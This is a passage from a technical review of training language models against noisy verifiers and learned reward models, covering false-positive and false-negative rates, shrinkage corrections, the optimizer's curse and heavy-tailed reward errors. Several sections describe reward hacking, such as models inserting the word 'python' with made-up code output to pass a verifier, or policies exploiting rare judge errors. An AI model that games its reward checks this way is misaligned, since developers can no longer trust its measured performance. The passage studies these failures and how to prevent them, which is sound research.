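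It doesn't explain the measured losses, however. Take $p_{\mathrm{ref}}=0.2$, $f=0.1$ and $m=0.2$. At $\beta=0.5$, the formula gives an end point of 84% with noise and almost 100% without. But El Mansouri and colleagues trained with $\beta=0.01$, where both end points are 100% to many decimal places. Even at $J=0.1$, the noisiest setting in their table, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The measured accuracies there were 48.4% and 35.0%. (The formula describes a fully flexible policy on its training prompts, while these accuracies are for a small network on new problems.)

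A limited training budget is a more likely cause. Rad and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The model started at about 12.8%.

| $J$ | $f$ | $m$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
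| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at $J=0$, as predicted. None of the runs used a KL penalty, and the noisy ones were still behind the accurate one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these experiments where longer runs would end.

Even when false negatives only slow learning, they can slow it a great deal. In their equation, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with accurate rewards, but only $1/t$ if the verifier produces false negatives. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about ten times as many steps in total with false negatives, compared with 3.2 times as many with accurate rewards. Few developers would train long enough for the two runs to reach similar error rates.

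The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the advantage gap is 52% of its error-free size when all the errors are false negatives, but only 23% when they are all false positives. On prompts that the policy usually solves, false negatives shrink the gap more. Rad and colleagues say that false positives are often more damaging, which this calculation supports for hard problems but not for easy ones.

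Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the KL penalty, the fixed budget and El Mansouri and colleagues' removal of ratio clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi also list results that $J$ alone doesn't predict. When researchers flipped the rewards of 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

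Results at $J=0$ are mixed too. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), random rewards improved Qwen3-1.7B by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points in mathematics, in line with the theory. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether clipping, test problems in the model's earlier training data, or the model's general strength explains this. An improvement over the starting model is therefore not enough to show that a verifier is informative.

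### Wrong answers that pass every time

Most verifiers repeat their errors when they check the same answer again. If a program has a bug that the tests miss, it passes every time. Some wrong answers therefore always pass and the others never do. The false-positive rate is the share that pass, and it changes as training changes which wrong answers the model gives.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer that always passes 7% of the time, and gives other wrong answers, which always fail, 63% of the time. The verifier also rejects 20% of correct answers at random. The error rates are $f=7/70=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, so $J$ is again 0.7. But the passing wrong answer always earns 1, while correct answers earn 0.8 on average. With these rewards and $\beta=0.05$, the formula for the optimal policy from the beginning of the report gives the passing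 wrong answer a probability of 93% and correct answers 7%. Under that policy, nearly every wrong answer passes, so $f$ is close to 1 and $J$ is about −0.2. If the verifier instead made errors independently at random each time it graded an answer, with the initial rates of $f=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, the optimal policy would be correct almost every time.

Without the false negatives, correct answers and the passing wrong answer would both receive a reward of 1. The policy would drop the other wrong answers and keep these two in their original ratio of 30 to 7, which gives a success rate of 81%. $J$ would then be zero, and further training would not improve the policy.

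Egashira and colleagues added errors to an accurate verifier of arithmetic problems. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and accuracy levelled off below what training with the accurate verifier achieved. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

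A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a false-negative rate near 1, but it only delayed training, because the models learned to get around the rule, in one case by answering in Chinese.

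Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested recurring errors that nobody had planted. The study used 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per task. One group of runs rewarded programs that passed these tests, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including five random seeds, 400 steps of GRPO and no KL penalty. Zhang fixed the main comparison and a 1.5-point margin in advance.

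The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had little effect on ability. On new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the models trained on the stronger tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. This agrees with the prediction by Rad and colleagues that an informative verifier doesn't change the outcome, but it is not a demanding test of that prediction, because both groups improved by only about 2 points and the interval allows for a loss of around a third of that improvement. The study can't test the lower end point that El Mansouri and colleagues derive, because that result requires a KL penalty.

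The random-error model fits less well in detail. Under this model, wrong programs should gradually disappear, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed at about 15% throughout. The share was also flat in a second family of models and fell slightly in a third, and it did not grow in either when Zhang trained them for 800 steps. The errors were concentrated in particular tasks, and checking 16 programs per task from the untrained model predicted where they would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so GRPO reinforced only those. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs, confirmed 48% as wrong, and attributed most of the rest to faulty tests and similar problems.

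These errors recurred as reliably as those planted by Egashira and colleagues, but they did not come to dominate the models' outputs, probably because each bug worked on only one task. The word "python" earned a reward on every prompt, so the models could learn it as a general habit, whereas a bug that passes the tests for one task does not help on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

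Correcting for $f$ and $m$ doesn't help against a recurring false positive. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies all advantages by the same positive number, so a wrong answer with a higher advantage than a correct one still has a higher one afterward. A more accurate verifier can help, even if it is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate verifier on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

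## Lasting errors in a learned reward under optimization

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, unlike a verifier that makes fresh errors each time it scores a response. If the reward model overrates a response, it does so at every training step, so the error never averages out and the policy learns to produce that response too often.

### How much of the gain is real

Standard Gaussian algebra shows how much of a policy's gain comes from error. Let the true reward $r$ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$ across the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The reward model's score is $r+u$, where the lasting error $u$ is independent of $r$ and Gaussian with mean zero and variance $t^2$.

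The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)\exp(u/\beta)$, apart from normalization. Because $r$ and $u$ are independent, each factor changes only its own variable. For the true reward, the exponent of the density becomes

$$-\frac{r^2}{2s^2}+\frac{r}{\beta}=-\frac{(r-s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}+\text{constant},$$

which is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $s^2/\beta$. In the same way, the average error rises from zero to $t^2/\beta$. The measured gain is therefore $(s^2+t^2)/\beta$, while the true gain is $s^2/\beta$.

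Moving the mean of a Gaussian by $m$ costs a KL divergence of $m^2$ divided by twice the variance. The two shifts together cost $(s^2+t^2)/(2\beta^2)$, and the penalty is $\beta$ times that. The net objective, which is the true gain minus the penalty, is

$$\frac{s^2}{\beta}-\frac{s^2+t^2}{2\beta}=\frac{s^2-t^2}{2\beta}.$$

Multiplying every score by the reliability $\lambda=s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ gives new scores with variance $\lambda s^2$. The true gain is then $\lambda s^2/\beta$, the penalty is half of that, and the net objective is $\lambda s^2/(2\beta)$. The table gives the values for $s^2=t^2=1$ and $\beta=0.5$.

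| Reward used in training | Measured gain | True gain | KL penalty | Net objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy, uncorrected | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Noisy, multiplied by $\lambda=0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The uncorrected policy gains as much true reward as the clean one, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is twice as large, and half of that divergence comes from optimizing errors in the learned reward. If the reliability is below one half, the net objective is negative, and by this measure the developer would do better not to train at all. This conclusion assumes that the KL penalty measures the real harm of leaving the reference policy. True reward never falls in this model.

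*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that gives the same loss. For Gaussian rewards already divided by $\beta$, the KL divergence between the policies for the true and approximate rewards is half the variance of the difference between those rewards. Here the divergence is $t^2/(2\beta^2)=2$, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the drop in the net objective from 1 to 0. The reference policy also has a divergence of 2 from the ideal policy, so training on the uncorrected reward brings the policy no closer to the ideal. Multiplying the scores by $\lambda$ halves the divergence.

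### Shrinking every score by the same factor

Multiplying each score by $\lambda$ replaces it with the expected true reward given that score, which is regression calibration applied to the reward being optimized. If the reliability is the same for every response, this changes the policy in the same way as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/\lambda$, from 0.5 to 1 in the example. A developer who tunes $\beta$ using a trusted measure of the net objective will reach the same policy without estimating $\lambda$.

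Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so uniform shrinkage does not change which response it chooses. The highest of 16 standard Gaussian draws averages 1.77. If the true reward and the error both have variance 1 ($s^2=t^2=1$), the winner's score therefore averages $1.77\times\sqrt2=2.50$, while its true reward averages 1.25. Halving all the scores corrects this overestimate on average.

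### Shrinking by each response's own reliability

Reward models score some responses more accurately than others. If the error variance for response $i$ is $t_i^2$, the reliability of its score is $\lambda_i=s^2/(s^2+t_i^2)$, and multiplying each score by its reliability can change the ranking. Let $s^2=1$, and suppose response A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25 and B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1. The expected true rewards are $0.8\times2.0=1.6$ for A and $0.5\times2.5=1.25$ for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

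*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same reversal for groups of candidates. A fixed bar on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and those it admits are worse on average. An evaluator who shrinks the scores admits too few from that group. With the variances above, 14.4% of noisily scored responses clear a bar of 1.5, with an average true reward of 1.1, compared with 9.0% of accurately scored responses, with an average of 1.6. When the bar applies to the expected true reward instead, 1.7% of noisily scored responses and 4.7% of accurately scored ones clear it.

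Engineers already use this correction when they choose between versions of a product. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment at Meta instead of applying one factor to all, and reports less bias and more accurate confidence intervals. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, shrinks each version's measured effect toward the average effect of 1.02%. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, but the measurements had an average standard error of 3.05%. After shrinkage, a version with that standard error keeps only about 28% of its measured distance from the average.

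GRPO, which compares each response with others in its group, is especially sensitive to a single inaccurate score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model mistakenly scores an odd response 20 and accurately scores a helpful one 8. The outlier raises the group average to 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the odd one gets +1.66. Training then makes the helpful response less likely.

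When the distributions aren't Gaussian, the expected true reward may be a nonlinear function of the score, or of several scores. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove that this expectation is still close to the best possible target when $\beta$ is large. To leading order, the remaining divergence from the ideal policy is the variance in true reward that the scores don't explain, divided by $2\beta^2$. Only more informative scores can reduce it. They also show that a response can beat another on every available score and still have a lower true reward, so the right combination of scores is not always an increasing function of each.

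### Noise works like a bonus

Unequal noise also changes which kinds of response the policy favors. Under the optimal policy, the total weight of a kind of response is its reference probability times the average of $\exp((r+u)/\beta)$. For Gaussian errors, the average of $\exp(u/\beta)$ is $\exp(t^2/(2\beta^2))$. A fixed bonus $b$ on every response of that kind would multiply its weight by $\exp(b/\beta)$, so the noise acts like a bonus of

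$$b=\frac{t^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose factual and speculative answers to a prompt have the same reference probability and the same distribution of true rewards. If the error variance is 0.25 for factual answers and 1 for speculative ones, then at $\beta=0.5$ the bonuses are 0.25 and 1. The difference of 0.75 makes the policy produce speculative answers 4.5 times as often as factual ones. Noise in the annotators' choices has the opposite effect, because it leads the reward model to undervalue qualities that are hard to judge.

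Shrinking the scores for each kind of answer by that kind's own reliability reverses this preference. The expected true rewards then have a variance of 0.8 among factual answers and 0.5 among speculative ones. This gives bonuses of 0.8 and 0.5, so the policy produces factual answers 1.8 times as often as speculative ones. The preference for factual answers is justified, because their more accurate scores make it easier to find the best ones.

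### Optimistic, expected and pessimistic rewards

Some reward models give a distribution of possible rewards for each response, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, instead of one score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives an optimistic and a pessimistic way to turn this distribution into a single reward for training. The conditional mean lies between the two resulting rewards.

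| Effective reward | Formula | Gaussian case | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic average | $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ | $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ | Try uncertain responses that might be very good |
| Conditional mean | $\mathbb{E}[r]$ | $\mu$ | Maximize the expected net objective |
| Pessimistic average | $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$ | $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ | Limit the harm if the distribution is wrong |

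The optimistic version averages the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the possible rewards, so its value exceeds the mean reward by the Jensen gap. This value is correct if the developer will learn the true rewards before the final choice and can drop the responses that turn out to be bad. If nobody will check the true rewards, the gap only favors responses whose rewards are more uncertain.

The conditional mean $\mu$ is best when the policy has to commit and the distribution over possible rewards is accurate. The net objective is linear in the reward, so averaging the objective over those rewards gives the same result as using $\mu$.

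In the pessimistic version, an adversary can replace the distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. In the Gaussian case, the penalty for lowering the mean by $m$ is $\beta m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The adversary minimizes the sum of the new mean and the penalty, $\mu-m+\beta m^2/(2\sigma^2)$, by choosing $m=\sigma^2/\beta$, which gives $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

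A risky response might have a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and a safe one a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimistic rewards are 1.25 for the risky response and 0.91 for the safe one, and the pessimistic rewards are 0.75 and 0.89, so the safe response scores higher only under the pessimistic rewards.

Pessimism also helps when a developer has only raw scores but knows how noisy they are for each kind of response. Subtracting $t^2/(2\beta)$ from the raw scores cancels the bonus that noise gives to a whole kind of response. In the example with speculative answers, this would make the two kinds equally common again. The policy would still favor overrated responses within each kind, because the correction subtracts the same amount from every response of that kind.

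Hahami and colleagues present $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled weight on the variance, since it leaves nothing to tune. But this depends on giving the adversary the same $\beta$ as the KL penalty on the policy, which they do for simplicity. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

### Reward ensembles

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. In 2024, Thomas Coste and coauthors tested three ways of combining these scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero, and for Gaussian scores it equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

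Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1, perhaps because they detected a flaw. The mean reward is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| $\beta$ | Pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance/($2\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At $\beta=0.2$, the variance rule gives a value far below any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the rule as a default, because small ensembles contain too little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains better policies.

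*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives more weight to models that better explain the training labels, and adds pessimism by multiplying each model's weight by $\exp(-r/\beta_2)$, where $r$ is the model's score and $\beta_2$ sets the degree of caution. If two equally reliable models score a reasoning step 1 and 0, the combined score at $\beta_2=0.5$ is 0.12. The pessimistic formula with the same $\beta$ is less cautious and gives 0.28.

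As with a panel of judges, disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal the errors that its members share, so none of these rules removes them. Jacob Eisenstein and coauthors found such shared errors in 2024. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team also found that using the lowest score can work worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

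### The optimizer's curse

Picking the best of several noisy estimates leads to disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased, because the winner is likely to have a positive error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If $K$ candidates have scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and reliability $\lambda$, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by

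$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard Gaussian draws. With 16 candidates and $s^2=t^2=1$, this is $0.5\times1.41\times1.77=1.25$, the gap found earlier for best-of-16. Replacing each score with the expected true value removes the average disappointment.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The study selects prompts rather than training weights, but the selection works the same way. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its current instruction, and the loop adopted the highest-scoring version if it beat the current one on a small set of test items. Most such loops reuse the same items in every round, so a prompt that happens to suit them keeps its advantage.

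Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 held-out items. With 16 test items, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate of its round was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The loop's own logs are enough to estimate this fraction, the reliability. Using the estimate to shrink the measured advantages cut the error in their average from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. Individual estimates were much less accurate, since the reliability computed from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

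More careful rules for accepting changes did not produce better prompts by the end of a run. Hu and Tang compared several such rules with greedy acceptance, which adopts any measured improvement, in a preregistered experiment with 32 pairs of runs. At 16 test items, a Bayesian rule that required a positive expected gain after shrinkage finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 0.1). Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. A standard significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on a question-classification task with two model sizes.

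One likely reason is that reusing the same test items already makes greedy acceptance stricter. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 60% but answered 12 of the 16 test items correctly. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the two prompts' errors are unrelated, this happens only 13% of the time, compared with 69% if the new prompt needed only 10, the lowest score above 60%. The current prompt's lucky score therefore already makes it hard to replace, and a stricter rule makes it harder still, which blocks some real improvements along with the false ones.

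Hu and Tang call this lock-in and say their data are consistent with it but do not prove it. In the one setting where they drew new test items every round, the final gain was no higher. There was also little left to gain after the start, since the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped a lot, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt.

Better measurement more clearly improved the accuracy of the reported gain. A loop's final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 test items, but by only 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 items the loop had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error in a run's reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

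### When reliability changes during optimization

Shrinkage works if the errors measured beforehand resemble those on the responses that optimization finds, but this condition can fail badly. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a refugee program in which no method of assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. A standard evaluation, which uses a predictive model to estimate the results of new assignments, still reported employment gains of around 60%.

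Using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy does not solve this problem, because models fitted to separate samples can share the same bias. One source of shared bias is regularization, which shrinks predictions toward zero where data are scarce. If the correct reward for a rare type of response is −3 and regularization shrinks the prediction to −0.3, a policy that produces more of these responses looks much better than it is. The model can still be accurate and well calibrated on past data, because those data contain few such responses.

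Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze an example in which an automated judge overrates only rare outputs. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs are bad. These have a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them +1. All other outputs have a true reward of 0, and the judge scores them correctly. The judge's mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.004. But at $\beta=0.1$, the policy that is optimal for the judge's reward multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}$, so 96% of its outputs are bad.

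Collecting human labels on ordinary outputs would rarely reveal the error. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in the notation used here, training against a corrected reward loses at most

$$\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{remaining error})$$

in the net objective, where the variance is over the outputs that people label. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability of an output during optimization and its probability in the labeled sample. When this ratio is 1, the bound matches the loss of $t^2/(2\beta)$ in the Gaussian model. In the example, labeling ordinary outputs makes the ratio at least 957.

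Their method, envelope sampling, chooses outputs for labeling in proportion to the highest probability that any policy optimized for a plausible reward would give them. One way to do this is to train a policy against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and keep its rarer outputs more often. On clinical notes and a test of flattery, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify.

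### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian model also assumes that extreme errors are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as $1/x^3$ does. If $u$ is heavy-tailed, the average of $\exp(u/\beta)$ is infinite, so the usual formula no longer gives an optimal policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach any measured reward at almost no KL cost while its true reward stays at the reference level. Suppose the error exceeds a million with probability $10^{-18}$, as under the $1/x^3$ rule. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises the average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only

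$$10^{-5}\left(\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}}-1\right)\approx0.0003.$$

With Gaussian scores of variance 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit when quality is unbounded and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

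They also tested two open reward models. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly Gaussian, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that those models have light-tailed errors, but it is weak evidence about newer ones under stronger attacks.

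A simple safeguard is to limit the reward of each response. Kwa and colleagues explain that limiting the average reward instead makes matters worse, because a policy can then reach nearly the maximum through rare extreme scores, and training favors copying the reference policy otherwise.

Another remedy is a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $a>1$,

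$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{a}\right].$$

Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes policies that make a few responses vastly more likely. For the policy that exploits one-in-$10^{18}$ errors, the divergence of order 2 is 18.4 instead of 0.0003. With a fixed limit on this divergence, the best policy weights each response by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, rather than by an exponential of its reward.

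Zhang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a small Qwen model. Because common reward models appear light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, reference scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties, they leveled off. The same pattern appeared when a policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model overrates. Some of the difference may come from the Rényi penalties being stricter, since the same $\beta$ was used throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

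*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it chooses among generated responses for each prompt. The paper uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that rewards are bounded and many responses score near the maximum. The method estimates how common high scores are, then weights responses almost exponentially by score when high scores are rare and more evenly when they are common. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

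### How gains grow with optimization and data

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against them. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work found the same decline with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

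The Gaussian model explains the rise but not the decline. Writing $D$ for the KL divergence and eliminating $\beta$ from the earlier formulas gives

$$\text{true gain}=s\sqrt{2\lambda D},\qquad\text{measured gain}=s\sqrt{2D/\lambda}.$$

Lower reliability flattens the true curve and steepens the measured one, but neither curve declines. A decline requires errors that get worse as the policy changes, as with the judge that overrates rare bad outputs.

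*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data. Its model treats responses as independent draws with a true reward of standard deviation $s$, and proves that with $M$ comparisons the true gain can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{D,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The limit on $D$ comes from the KL divergence, as in the Gaussian model with $\lambda=1$. The limit on $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data say nothing about the others. The best of $2pM$ suitable responses is only about $s\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

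Extra comparisons therefore bring diminishing returns. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit only from $3.8s$ to $5.2s$, and the KL divergence worth allowing only from about 7 to 13.

To test the predicted growth, the study trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to tell which logarithmic form is right for that model.

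The study used the gold reward to find the best $n$ for each dataset. A developer without such a measure could stop too early or continue past the peak, so the reported gains are those achievable with a well-chosen $n$. In the theory, continuing does no harm because the proxy in its constructions is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. The policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward at any KL divergence. The declines measured in practice therefore show that trained reward models differ from this expected reward on the responses that optimization selects.
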